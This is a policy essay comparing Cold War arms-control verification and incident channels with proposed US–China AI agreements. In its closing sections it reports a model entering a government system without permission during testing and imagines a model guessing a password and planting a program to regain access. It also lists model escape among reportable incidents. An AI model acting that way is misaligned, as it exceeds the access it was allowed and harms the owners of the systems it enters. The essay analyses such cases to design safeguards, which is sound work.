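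Soviet encryption increased sharply around 1981. Ralph Earle, the last chief American negotiator of SALT II, thought Moscow had stepped it up after Washington made clear that it would not ratify the treaty. Moscow insisted that the encryption was within the rules. The Heritage Foundation's *Violating SALT* called it a violation, while the Federation of American Scientists' *Charges of Treaty Violations* (1984) said that Moscow was obviously trying to exploit loopholes. Michael Krepon, an expert on compliance, said in Time's *Questions About Soviet Cheating* that critics of arms control routinely labelled such exploitation a violation. Reagan cited encryption as one reason for abandoning SALT II in 1986, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

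Coding the accuracy data alone looks like an honest difference over an unclear clause. Coding most of the signals from the SS-25 is harder to excuse, because the missile's throw-weight was in dispute and, as the Reagan administration pointed out, the United States had no other normal source for the figure. Even uncoded signals would have left some doubt. *Analysis and Compliance Enforcement in SALT Verification*, by a critic of the treaty, reports that American estimates of the volume of existing Soviet missiles were uncertain by about 10 percent. Nobody can reliably detect a 5 percent change from such a baseline.

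### Inspectors at the factory gate

The INF Treaty of 1987 abolished American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Satellites alone could not check this ban, because the missiles were small and could be moved by truck at night. In the first round of talks the Americans had proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", which Moscow rejected as spying. Coe and Vaynman recount that American officials then decided they could not accept their own proposal, since Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology and radar in American factories.

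The final treaty opened much less to inspection and set out the terms in detail. The governments exchanged lists of every missile, launcher and site, and each country's inspectors visited the other's sites to count. By June 1991 they had also watched the destruction of 2,692 missiles, 1,846 Soviet and 846 American. Each side could make 20 short-notice visits a year to listed sites for three years, then 15 a year for five years and 10 a year for another five. Once inspectors named a site, the hosts had nine hours to get them there.

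The hardest case was a Soviet factory at Votkinsk that had made the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and still made the SS-25, which the treaty allowed. The two missiles had similar first stages, so an SS-20 might have left the factory in an SS-25's canister. The treaty let up to 30 Americans live beside the gate and measure whatever came out, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Magna, Utah. The Americans installed an X-ray machine that scanned only a short section of each missile, enough to tell the two types apart without revealing the rest of the SS-25's design.

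START I, signed in July 1991, combined most of these methods and added some. It counted warheads as well as launchers, so inspectors could pick a missile and look at its front end, up to ten times a year. The hosts could cover the warheads to hide their shape but not their number. START also settled the dispute over telemetry. With limited exceptions, each side had to broadcast its test data unencrypted, then hand over the recordings and the information needed to interpret them. In the treaty's fifteen years in force, the Americans carried out more than 600 inspections and the Russians more than 400.

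| Measure | Doubt it removed | What the two sides still disputed |
|---|---|---|
| Data exchange (INF, START) | How many missiles the other side said it had, and where | Whether the list was complete: in 1990 East Germany revealed that it had SS-23s, a banned type; Moscow said it had handed them over before signing |
| Notifications (START) | Whether a missile on the move was hidden or merely in transit | Little |
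| Short-notice inspections | Whether declared sites matched the lists | Sites that nobody had listed |
| Monitoring at factory gates | Whether a permitted factory was making a banned missile | How to use the X-ray machine: in March 1990 Soviet officials sent out three missiles unscanned |
| Warhead inspections (START) | How many warheads a missile carried | Whether covers were so bulky that they hid the number too |
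| Shared telemetry (START) | A missile's throw-weight | Very little |

The INF inspections ended in 2001, when both governments believed the banned missiles were gone. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a new ground-launched cruise missile beyond 500 kilometres, but would not say publicly which one, to protect its sources. Russia replied that it did not know what the Americans meant. The United States did not name the missile, the 9M729, until late 2017. American intelligence officials later said that Russia had tested it to long range from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships or aircraft, and to short range from a mobile one. Together, they said, these tests let Russia develop a mobile missile with a forbidden range.

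Russia said that the 9M729 could fly only 480 kilometres, and in January 2019 it displayed the missile's launch canister near Moscow. American officials stayed away because nobody can judge a missile's range from its canister. NATO's members backed the American charge, and the United States left the treaty that August. Inspectors at the right factory might have settled the dispute. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* notes that in 2023 Russia also suspended its part in the transparency process of New START, the successor to START I.

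### Why an innocent government may refuse

Coe and Vaynman argue that a government can always prove its compliance by letting the other side look everywhere, so fear of secret cheating alone cannot explain why arms control is rare. But an inspector who can confirm that a base holds no banned missiles can also learn how to attack the base. A workable deal must reveal enough to make cheating risky, but not so much that the inspecting side would do better to use what it has learned.

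Their model turns the first requirement into an inequality. Leaving out the discount they apply to future gains, a government will comply if

(s + d(1 − s)) × V ≥ s × G − c

where s is the chance that a secret weapons programme succeeds in a given period, d is the chance that the other side detects it if it has not yet succeeded, V is what the deal saves the two sides, G is the gain from having the weapons and c is the programme's cost. The left side includes success because new weapons cannot stay secret for long, so the deal ends either way.

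Suppose s is 0.1, V is 10, G is 50 and c is 1. The temptation on the right is then 4, and the deal holds only if d is at least one in three. Satellites that would catch one programme in five are not enough, but inspectors who raised the chance to one in two would be enough. Now suppose that any monitoring good enough to catch six in ten would also expose the country's air defences. A deal is still possible if d is at least one in three but below six in ten. If the weapons were more valuable, with G at 80, d would have to be at least two in three, and no level of inspection would satisfy both sides.

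Their most troubling case is Iraq in the 1990s. UN inspectors needed to enter Saddam Hussein's palaces and question the security office that had hidden his weapons programmes, but that office was also responsible for protecting him. The CIA, which was backing plots to overthrow him, had penetrated the inspection teams. Saddam obstructed the visits, and senior American officials concluded that he had weapons to hide. But he had strong reasons to obstruct them even if he had no weapons, and the misreading contributed to a war.

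States can also want to keep a weakness secret. In the early 1930s Britain resisted inspections of its forces partly because they would have revealed how few supplies it had and alarmed the French, who were counting on British help against Germany. Battleships, by contrast, took years to build in open yards, so the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s worked for over a decade without inspectors.

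Many people think this theory gives too much weight to secrets and too little to politics. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, holds that China and Russia want to overturn the stability that the United States wants to preserve, and that no agreement can reconcile these aims. The historian John Maurer argues in *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) that successful agreements served several purposes at once, including seeking advantage. If they are right, better inspections would change little. Coe and Vaynman reply that even a government seeking superiority should prefer to get it cheaply, and that hawks can block treaties mainly because safe inspections rarely satisfy them.

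The INF talks support both sides of this argument. The narrower inspections did reduce the risk to secrets, but the Soviet leadership also changed its mind about what the risk had been, concluding that its generals were mostly protecting themselves from embarrassment. A government can cite its secrets when it simply does not want a deal, much as some American officials used doubts about seismic monitoring to hold off a complete nuclear test ban. The theory therefore explains the terms of the inspections better than why Gorbachev wanted a treaty. A rival's refusal of an inspection is weak evidence of cheating unless the inspectors have offered a version that protects the secret.

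### Six ways to check a data centre

AI seems close to the worst case for checking compliance. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, argue that arms control is hardest when a technology's military and civilian uses look alike and it is widely used in both the economy and the armed forces. The same chips answer schoolchildren's questions and plan air strikes. Better sensors might not help, because technology that improves monitoring can also improve espionage, as *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) points out.

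*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) from the research organisation RAND, divides the problem of checking a limit on large-scale AI into four questions. Inspectors have to establish whether a developer did what it declared, whether what it declared was within the rules, whether its known data centres did anything else, and whether it has hidden ones. A cheat will exploit the weakest check, so the scheme is only about as good as that one. The paper describes six layers of checks, each of which could in principle cover all four questions.

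| Layer | What the checker learns | What could leak or go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | Which code and data produced a given model | The owner may hack the chip and falsify its records; a foreign chipmaker may hide a tracker or an off switch |
| Taps on the network between chips | Samples of the data that chips exchange | The tap could copy the model or sabotage the system |
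| Sensors for power, heat and the like | Whether the chips worked harder than the declared jobs required | How busy a site is, and when; small violations disappear in the margin of error |
| Whistleblowers | Whatever an employee has seen | Trade secrets; a state may silence its staff |
| Interviews with staff | Accounts that do not match | Names and knowledge useful to a foreign spy service |
| National intelligence | Whatever agencies can collect | Almost anything; other countries cannot easily check the evidence |

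The three layers that depend on people could start soon, but nobody knows how well they would work against a determined state. The chip features could give the clearest view, but they have the worst security record. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified security module made by Intel. If today's chips proved unfit, replacing 4 million of them at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Baker and colleagues are therefore seriously interested in separate devices that both countries could design together, keep simple and take apart at random to look for hidden functions.

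Baker and colleagues and *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report led from Oxford, both propose methods that would let inspectors check data without learning its secrets, as the X-ray machine at Votkinsk did for missiles. In the Oxford version, the developer's equipment calculates a short string of characters from each file it uses and gives the string to the inspectors. Nobody can reconstruct the file from the string, but changing a single letter of the file would change the string. Later, the inspectors choose random stretches of training, and the developer brings the real files from those stretches to a neutral data centre that both countries have built and guard together. Computers there confirm that the strings match and run the agreed tests, and only the result leaves the building. A thousand pass-or-fail answers reveal at most a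 thousand bits, while a model with a trillion parameters stored at eight bits each contains eight trillion bits.

Rerunning a few stretches of a training run can be enough to catch cheating. If a developer has falsified one stretch in ten, inspectors who rerun 30 have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.9³⁰). If it has falsified one in a hundred, the chance falls to 26 percent, so this method suits large violations much better than small ones. Computers also never reproduce a training run exactly, so a clever cheat could pass off some falsification as normal variation.

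Hidden data centres remain a problem, because a country can show inspectors what it has but cannot easily show that it has nothing else. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that wants to stop the race to superintelligence, have proposed ways to account for a country's chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests giving each chip a unique identifier, counting the chips on site, and comparing a building's power use with what that number of chips should need. If inspectors can account for 950,000 of a country's million chips, a secret project can have at most 50,000, plus any the country made in secret.

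MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would also slow the connections between chips, so that the chips could still run existing models but not train large new ones. It cites as a precedent the round-the-clock cameras used by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) goes through the agency's tools one by one to see which might carry over to AI.

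Harack and colleagues judge that governments could not verify rules for data centres today but could after about five years of serious effort. They are much less hopeful about AI in weapons. Armies will not want a rival to know where their chips are, although Harack and colleagues think a sealed, monitored container of chips could move around without revealing its position. Bessent's version of the Shenzhen understanding covers AI in major military operations, which is therefore one of the hardest areas to check.

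SALT II's clause on encryption would be a bad model for AI. Data centres encrypt most of their traffic for ordinary commercial reasons, so a ban on encryption that "impedes verification" would put every company under suspicion from the first day. START listed what each side had to hand over, and that approach would suit AI much better. Companies could hand over chip counts, power records and file strings while keeping their models, training data and customers' conversations private. The two governments could copy the 1972 promise almost unchanged, by agreeing not to interfere with satellites that photograph data centres and not to start hiding cooling plants under new roofs.

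### What Beijing and Washington fear

In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned the American chipmaker Nvidia to explain possible "backdoors" in the H20, a chip it made for the Chinese market. American legislators had been calling for advanced chips to report their location, and the regulator cited claims that the technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. An American official sees location reporting as a way to prevent smuggling, but a Chinese official sees that it would reveal where China's computers are and might let a rival turn them off. Baker and colleagues acknowledge the problem, since a chip that refuses to run forbidden work enforces the rules as well as checking them, and they suggest requiring several countries to approve any shutdown.

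Declaring chips would also be awkward for Beijing because an honest list would show which restricted American chips had reached China anyway and how far the shortage had set Chinese companies back. Britain had a similar worry about its empty stores. Secrecy also fits an older Chinese view that openness favours the stronger side. The physicist Li Bin, of Tsinghua University, has explained that China kept the size of its small nuclear arsenal vague so that an enemy could never be sure of destroying all of it.

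Safety data can look like a trap too. A rival can judge how good a model is from tests of what it can do in a cyberattack. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, warn that Beijing would see pressure on its open-source models as a "backdoor" way to hold back its industry. Access is also uneven. Anyone can download and test most leading Chinese models, but the American company Anthropic turned down a Chinese think tank that asked to use its Mythos model.

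American critics fear that the United States would keep an agreement and China would not. *AI Dialogue with China*, published by R Street, a Washington think tank that favours free markets, advises the government to talk but sign nothing. It warns that Japan left the naval treaty system in 1934 after its rivals had planned their fleets around the limits, and that the Soviet Union built a huge biological weapons programme after signing the 1972 convention that banned such weapons. It adds that an AI programme that complies with an agreement looks just like one that violates it.

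The naval example is weaker than it seems. Japan left the agreement openly, and other navies could see what it was building, so the checking worked even though the agreement ended. The Biological Weapons Convention is a much better warning, but it had no inspections, so it is an argument only against unchecked bans. R Street is right that the checks for AI do not exist yet. If the two governments signed a limit on training now, each would have to trust the other in the way that proved so harmful with biological weapons.

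### Exchange tests first, or agree on limits?

Since May 2026, American experts have disagreed about what the AI dialogue should produce. Chris McGuire, who worked for the Biden administration, wants agreements that constrain China's AI development and, to a lesser degree, America's. The analyst Paul Triolo wants the two governments to define red lines on issues such as AI-enabled cyberattacks, biosecurity and model theft. MacCarthy and Schonander think both plans ask too much. They propose regular meetings where technical officials would share ways to test models and reduce their risks, but not negotiate. They would leave red lines until the two sides have built some trust.

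*A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) calls a similar idea "AI safety in parallel". Each country would make its own AI safer for its own reasons, and binding agreements would be a bonus. American officials need not believe a Chinese official who says Beijing takes a danger seriously, but a few hours of technical discussion would show whether the Chinese side had thought about it. Without such talks, each government will assume the other is doing nothing.

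Exchanges on AI safety also need to protect some secrets, because a test for whether a model can design a new pathogen may teach people how to build a model that can. Sheehan would share a technique that made models 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable, even with an adversary, but would keep the discussion general if the safety gain were smaller relative to the capability gain. That seems a sensible rule, though nobody can measure safety or capability that precisely.

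Harack and colleagues estimate that two states could already verify an agreement to share knowledge of AI risks, provided each accepted that the other might misuse it. This is a reason to start with exchanges. But exchanging test methods won't build network taps or a neutral data centre, so if officials do nothing else for five years, limits will be no easier to check than they are now. Sheehan admits that the parallel approach may not be enough if the technology moves quickly.

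The superpowers got around this by testing their checks before they had a treaty that needed them. They held joint nuclear tests in 1988, two years before the protocol those tests were meant to inform. In September 1989, at a meeting in Wyoming, the two governments agreed to rehearse START's verification. In 1990, a year before they signed the treaty, each showed the other's inspectors the front end of a large missile. The trials did not limit any weapons, but they revealed problems with the covers and procedures while mistakes still had few consequences.

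American and Chinese experts could do the same with an AI model whose weights are already public, which would leave very little to steal. They could attach a jointly designed power sensor or network tap to a small cluster, train the model again and see whether the inspectors' account matched the operators'. In a pilot with Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute tested a model without either side seeing the other's secrets, which is a modest precedent for the confidential part. Both governments might accept such a trial because it wouldn't slow their companies.

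The two sides can misread even an exchange that sets no limits. If Chinese officials share testing methods, as Bessent expects, and hand over a test for dangerous biological knowledge, Americans may assume that Chinese companies have to pass it. MacCarthy and Schonander treat the Lima sentence on nuclear weapons as a model because each leader affirmed a policy that suited his own country and did not depend on the other's. On that view, a government that later changed its policy would have broken no promise, but few members of Congress are likely to agree. Officials who share a test should therefore say whether their own companies must use it, and whether they would tell the other side if that changed.

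## Keep a working channel for doubts and incidents

Better checks produce more doubts, because satellites and inspectors keep finding things that could be innocent or forbidden. According to a 1976 White House paper in the Ford Presidential Library, the Americans proposed a forum for such questions in 1969, in the second week of the first SALT talks. It became the Standing Consultative Commission.

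### How the commission handled a complaint

Each government sent a commissioner, a deputy and as many advisers as it liked. The first American commissioner, Sidney Graybeal, had spent fourteen years at the CIA working on foreign missiles, and the Soviet one, G. I. Ustinov, was a general. They met in Geneva at least twice a year, and either could call an extra session or write to the other in between. Most of their work was dull, such as writing rules for dismantling old launchers so thoroughly that repairing a silo would take longer than building a new one. Graybeal's successor, Robert Buchheim, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that complaints took up only a small fraction of the time (*Briefing on SALT I Compliance*, 1979). The dull work probably made complaints easier to handle, because the two sides already had agreed definitions and some practice with each other when disputes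 arose.

The commission met in private, and its regulations barred it from publishing anything unless both commissioners agreed. Graybeal said the rule did not stop a government from publishing whatever it thought necessary. He valued privacy because the two sides could discuss an odd-looking radar without outsiders immediately declaring a violation. Buchheim defended privacy as a matter of pride, saying the Soviets would tolerate the word "cheating" in a closed room but not "out in the street", and neither would he.

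An American complaint began when intelligence analysts noticed a possible violation. Officials from several agencies studied the evidence and considered whether raising it would reveal how the United States had found out. They then gave the president options, and he decided. On 5 March 1975, Gerald Ford, Kissinger, the defense secretary and the head of the CIA discussed SALT compliance for nearly an hour, according to the National Security Council minutes (1975). In Geneva, the commissioners handled the more delicate complaints with only their deputies and secretaries in the room, but they still exchanged formal statements. The Soviet answers convinced Graybeal that the questions were reaching the Politburo.

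### Silos without missiles, and shelters over silos

The US government published an account of these complaints in February 1978 and another in July 1979. By then the Americans had raised eight questions and the Soviets six.

One American question concerned the central rule of the SALT I Interim Agreement, which forbade both sides to start new silos for long-range missiles after 1 July 1972. In 1973 American analysts found the Soviets building silos of an unfamiliar design at several missile bases. The United States asked for a special session and raised its first complaints there. The CIA's *Standing Consultative Commission (SCC)* (1976) dates the opening of that session to 28 January 1975. The Soviet side answered that the silos were hardened posts from which crews would control launches. The Americans checked this by collecting more intelligence while discussions continued through 1975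 and 1976, and the intelligence supported the Soviet explanation. Early in 1977 they closed the case but kept watching, since a silo meant for a missile would eventually have to receive one.

The Soviet complaint concerned shelters over Minuteman silos. American crews had long used shelters of 300 or 700 square feet to keep the weather out. In 1973 they began strengthening the silos and switched to prefabricated shelters of about 2,700 square feet. Between four and twelve stood at any time, each for ten days to four weeks. The Soviets called this deliberate concealment. The United States replied that the shelters were only for the weather, and in 1977 it cut their size by almost half while insisting that it had complied all along. The Soviets said the smaller shelters still hid too much, and the Americans refused to do more.

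At the SALT II talks in November 1978, the Soviets gave a better reason. They could not tell silos for the single-warhead Minuteman II from silos for the Minuteman III, which carried several warheads and would count against a separate ceiling. The United States stopped using the shelters in May 1979.

Both governments had an innocent explanation, yet settling the first case took about four years and the second six. Part of the delay came before anyone complained. Graybeal defended the time officials spent checking their facts, but he also warned that a doubt left alone "will become a boil". Privacy let each side change what it did without admitting fault. In a third case, a Soviet air-defence radar seemed to be tracking missiles in a way the ABM Treaty forbade. The Soviets denied testing it in that way, and the activity stopped soon afterwards.

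The Soviet Union did once admit a violation. It had to dismantle 51 old launchers by early 1976 to make up for new missiles on submarines, and it was late with 41 of them. The Americans were about to raise this when the Soviets told them, named a date for catching up and agreed to hold back further submarines until then. Graybeal called it the only clear violation he knew of, and it broke the commission's dismantling timetable rather than the limit on missiles.

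### Why it worked less well in the 1980s

In 1979 the Senate Intelligence Committee called the commission a valuable forum but expected Moscow to exploit every ambiguity in SALT II. Both judgements held up. The commission had handled doubts well when more information could remove them. But the disputes of the 1980s over coded missile signals and the SS-25 depended on secrets that neither government would reveal. The radar at Krasnoyarsk was a real breach, so no explanation could have helped.

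The Reagan administration also thought little of the commission. Everard writes in *Arms Control Discourse* that its role shrank between 1981 and 1985, and that public charges of cheating further narrowed what it could usefully discuss. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger likened it to an Orwellian memory hole. Reagan complained in *National Security Decision Directive 260* (Office of the Historian) that extensive exchanges there had neither stopped the Soviet violations nor produced adequate explanations.

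He was partly right, but the public charges, which from 1984 came in regular reports to Congress, removed what had made the earlier exchanges useful, because an official gains little by quietly changing his country's conduct after it has been condemned on television. It also did not help that the Americans were demanding compliance with SALT II, which they had declined to ratify. Graybeal had said in 1979 that the Soviets would try to keep compliance questions from undermining the agreements as long as they thought SALT served their interests. By the mid-1980s, neither government was sure that it did.

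### The navies kept meeting

In May 1967 an American destroyer, the *Walker*, collided with Soviet warships in the Sea of Japan on two successive days. A year later a Soviet bomber crashed into the sea after flying low past an American aircraft carrier. The United States proposed talks in 1968, and the Soviet Union accepted in 1970. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 deals with how a captain or a pilot should behave:

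- obey the international rules for avoiding collisions;
- do not aim guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships, or make mock attacks on them from the air;
- do not shine searchlights on the other ship's bridge;
- keep clear of a carrier that is launching or landing aircraft;
- use agreed signals to show what your ship is about to do.

Captains could follow these rules without legal advice, and a photograph could often show who had broken one. But the negotiators left out the most obvious rule, a minimum distance. Soviet admirals wanted one, but the Americans refused, preferring the general duty to navigate safely. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Revisit Incidents at Sea* notes that the question was still open 45 years later. It favours fixed distances, partly because a captain must now guess at what point a low, fast pass by an attack aircraft shows hostile intent.

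When something went wrong, the navies protested through their attachés and discussed the pattern of incidents at a yearly review. Officers ran these meetings and kept them out of the news. The first meeting led to a 1973 protocol that protected merchant ships too.

Their hardest year was probably 1980. That April, the United States counted eight Soviet violations around the *Harlan County*, a ship it had sent to watch exercises in the Barents Sea. The Soviet Union had invaded Afghanistan four months earlier, and the head of the American navy thought of postponing the review. M. J. Cifrino, a Pentagon legal adviser, objected that the Soviets could call a postponement a breach, and that the review was where the navy should seek redress. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) recounts that the American delegation was in Moscow two weeks later.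 It skipped the lavish outings, and the Soviet officers kept pointing out that their navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

The usual figures are more than 100 serious incidents a year in the late 1960s and about 40 a year after the agreement. These numbers are rounded and depend on what each navy called serious, but the Naval Historical Foundation's *Trust Began with a Lie* (2016) also reports a substantial fall in the first decade.

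The agreement may not deserve all the credit for the fall in incidents, which seems to have begun before the signing. Relations were already improving by then, and the war in Vietnam, which had brought the two fleets close together, was winding down. The agreement also did not stop Soviet ships from deliberately bumping American ones in the Black Sea in 1988, in a dispute over Soviet territorial waters. In the year before the 2016 review, with the same rules still in force, the Americans reported several aggressive approaches by Russian ships and aircraft, according to Stars and Stripes' *Navy chief* (2016).

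John Lehman, Reagan's navy secretary and a critic of détente, provides better evidence than the totals. Winkler quotes him as saying in 1983 that when a kind of Soviet harassment became a pattern, the Americans raised it at the yearly meeting "and those practices stopped". The Americans in turn changed how their fighters approached Soviet bombers. The agreement therefore seems to have changed the habits of captains and pilots, though it could do little once a government wanted its forces to behave dangerously.

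### A telephone in Beijing

The maritime agreement that the American and Chinese defence ministries signed in 1998 set up meetings but no rules of conduct. At the meetings, the Americans wanted to discuss how ships and aircraft should behave when they met, but Chinese officers objected to the American surveillance patrols themselves, and some argued that safety rules would only make the patrols easier. The Soviet navy had no such objection, because it followed American fleets around the world and wanted the same freedom.

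On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance aircraft south-east of Hainan island. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged American plane landed on Hainan without permission. For hours the American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, could not get senior Chinese officials to take his calls. China held the 24 crew members for eleven days. The two countries did not discuss the collision in their maritime talks until that September, and they did not adopt detailed rules for such encounters until 2014.

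By then they also had a defence hotline, but a hotline works only if both sides answer. After House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in August 2022, China suspended several sets of military talks, as well as talks on crime and climate. At the same time, Chinese forces began unprecedented exercises around the island, according to *Naval Incident Management in Europe, East Asia and South East Asia* (2023), a study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, US defence secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his counterpart, but the Chinese military did not connect the call. The former diplomat Kimmel thinks the same could happen to an AI hotline during a politically sensitive incident.

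In 1980 Cifrino argued that a crisis was the reason to meet. Beijing has tended to treat meetings as a favour it can withdraw to show displeasure, and the Americans have sometimes done the same to others. Any AI channel has to be designed to keep working despite this habit.

### What counts as a serious incident

Neither government's September text defines the AI "incidents" that the new channel is for. The qualifier "serious" comes from Bessent. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that he had proposed an alert system to Chinese officials in New York that month, and that chip export controls were kept out of the talks. In November, Bessent again spoke of the two countries alerting each other to "serious incidents", according to The Straits Times. A week later, EconoTimes found no public information on who would staff the channel, what either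 side had to report, or what should follow an alert.

The 1971 US–Soviet agreement on nuclear accidents is a useful model. It required immediate notice of certain events, such as an unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war. In less clear situations, it let each side send information or ask for it. The Standing Consultative Commission later negotiated a protocol to get the urgent notices through faster. An AI channel could also combine a short list of compulsory warnings with a general right to ask. The list below is a sketch, not a proposal from either government:

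- an AI system under test or in commercial use gets into computers in the other country, or in an unknown place, without permission;
- a company loses control of a copy of one of its most capable models, through escape or theft;
- a company finds that somebody has used its model to get substantial help towards a biological, chemical or nuclear attack.

The third may be the easiest to agree on. Kimmel polled seven former American officials who had worked on dialogues with China and six people from the AI safety field. Such weapons ranked near the top when he combined importance with the chance of progress.

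Each of the three describes an event that an engineer can recognise within hours, without deciding whether it is "serious" or assessing the damage, which may take weeks. But the first has to leave out government hacking. Both countries' spies break into each other's computers and neither government will report it, so both would be agreeing in bad faith to a rule they meant to break. With this exception, the side receiving a report will sometimes wonder whether the accident was really espionage.

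Graybeal warned that an overly precise rule invites the other side to design around it. This is less of a problem for a rule about incident warnings than for a weapons limit, because few companies will plan an accident around the definition, and the general right to ask questions covers incidents the list leaves out.

Bessent's phrase about incidents involving a government's own models is also unclear. If a gang in a third country attacked an American bank with a Chinese model it had downloaded, Beijing could not report the attack because it would not know about it. The duty to report should depend on which company runs the system, or has lost control of it, not on the model's nationality.

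### Who answers, who reports and how fast

If the incident channel goes to China's trade negotiators, as at least part of the AI dialogue has, a dispute over tariffs could close it, and the negotiators are not on duty at night. The military hotline already has a poor record. Computer emergency teams would be a better choice because they routinely warn foreign counterparts about malicious software, but they would need a way to wake a senior official. A Chinese technical office may not dare to answer an American message without political approval, so both governments should authorise their teams in advance to send at least one reply, "We have received this and are checking".

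The channel also needs regular traffic. The operators of the Moscow–Washington hotline, which opened in 1963, tested it every hour, often with passages from literature. From 1988 the two governments also ran Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, whose staff exchanged thousands of routine treaty notices and so knew the equipment and each other. Kelly and colleagues similarly argue for regular contact on AI before the first crisis. A weekly test message and a yearly review of minor cases would take little effort, and a missed test would reveal a broken or abandoned line before anyone needed it.

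Neither government can warn the other about an incident that a company has not reported to it. China's 2025 rules on cybersecurity incidents give operators of ordinary networks four hours to report significant ones, and operators of critical infrastructure one hour. California's 2025 AI law gives developers fifteen days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. It also counts a loss of control over a model as an incident only if somebody dies or is hurt. If a model quietly entered a foreign ministry's computers, American officials might therefore not learn of it in time to warn anybody. A channel between governments requires domestic rules that make companies report the same events, on a shorter deadline than the governments have for warning each other.

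Twelve hours from discovery seems a reasonable limit for the first message, provided it can be incomplete. It should give a time, the addresses of the affected computers and the name of an engineer to call, and state whether the model is still running. A fuller account can follow in three days. If the rule required a full explanation at once, lawyers would delay the warning until they had one.

Companies and governments will hesitate to give warnings that can become evidence against them. The Soviet Union's admission that it was late in dismantling launchers was used this way. In September 1979, just before the Senate hearing, the newspaper columnist Jack Anderson used CIA documents to portray the episode as Soviet cheating and accused Moscow of lying about when it had finished the dismantling. Graybeal and a CIA official disputed much of this, but only behind closed doors, and the transcript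 came out weeks later.

The AI agreement could say that a warning is confidential and is not an admission of fault, and that neither government will use the message itself to justify sanctions or a prosecution. The protection should cover only the message, so that American investigators who find proof of spying in their own logs remain free to act on it. Otherwise, a government could excuse any attack by reporting it as an accident. Confidentiality would still be imperfect, because members of Congress will want to know about the warnings and officials will leak. The commission dealt with that by telling six congressional committees of its agreed understandings in confidence, and the AI agreement would need a similar arrangement.

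### One escaped model, two rules

OpenAI has disclosed that in June 2026, during internal training and evaluation, one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health insurance statistics. The company found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records, EconoTimes reports. Suppose a Chinese company's model does something similar to the computers of an American state's health department. The model is taking a hacking test, and a wrong setting has left it connected to the internet. It treats the department's server as part of the test, guesses a password and leaves a program behind to get back in.

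| Hours after entry | Rule: report "serious incidents" | Rule: report any entry without permission within 12 hours of discovery |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Engineers notice and stop the model. The company's lawyers see no damage and decide that the incident is not serious. | Engineers notice and stop the model. The company calls its regulator within two hours. |
| 18 | Beijing knows nothing. | Beijing sends the time, the address of the server and an engineer's number. |
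| 30 | American analysts find the program, trace it to China and suspect spies. | American analysts find the program where the message said it would be. |
| 36 | Washington asks Beijing about it. The Chinese duty officer checks and sincerely denies any knowledge. | The two sides' engineers discuss how to remove the program. |
| 120 | The company confesses. Washington concludes that Beijing lied. | The case goes on the agenda of the next review. |

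Nobody in the left-hand column has acted in bad faith. The lawyers took "serious" to refer to the damage done, while the Americans took it to cover any break-in at a health department. The duty officer told the truth as he knew it, but his denial looks worse than silence would have. At hour 36 some American officials would want to retaliate, and those who had assumed that Beijing controls its companies closely would be the most confident that retaliation was justified.

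The precise rule does not prove that the break-in was an accident, so American analysts would still compare the message with their own records to see whether the intruder had behaved like a model trying to pass a test or had gone looking for particular people's files. If the company hid the escape, events would follow the left-hand column instead of the right-hand one, except that Beijing would have a clear rule for punishing the company and could show Washington that it had done so.

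## Judge an accusation of bad faith

Between 1980 and 1985 the American government accused the Soviet Union of building a forbidden radar in Siberia, running a secret germ weapons programme and supplying poison that its allies sprayed on villages in Laos and Cambodia. Moscow denied all three charges. It was lying about the radar and the germ weapons, and very probably telling the truth about the poison. Soviet officials would have denied a true charge as firmly as a false one, so their denials were almost useless as evidence.

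### The charges of 1984 and 1985

On 23 January 1984 Reagan sent Congress a report on Soviet compliance with arms agreements. The accompanying fact sheet (Reagan Library, 1984) lists seven matters and gives a degree of certainty for each. Enough information has come out since to check most of them.

| Charge | Certainty in January 1984 | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive biological weapons programme | "Repeatedly violated" | True |
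| Toxins used in Laos, Cambodia and Afghanistan | "Repeatedly violated" | Very doubtful |
| Too little notice of a 1981 military exercise | Violated | Largely true; Moscow gave notice but left out details |
| Coded missile signals | Violated | Partly a dispute over an unclear clause |
| Radar near Krasnoyarsk | "Almost certainly" violated | True |
| SS-25 as a second new missile | "Probable" violation | Probably true |
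| Banned SS-16 missiles at Plesetsk | "Probable" violation | Probably true, on later Russian accounts |
| Nuclear tests above 150 kilotons | "Likely" violation | Very probably false |

American officials expressed more certainty about the toxins than about the radar. They also combined the toxins and the germ weapons programme in a single finding, although the toxin charge was the weakest in the report and the germ weapons charge was the best founded. This made it hard for a senator to accept one charge and question the other.

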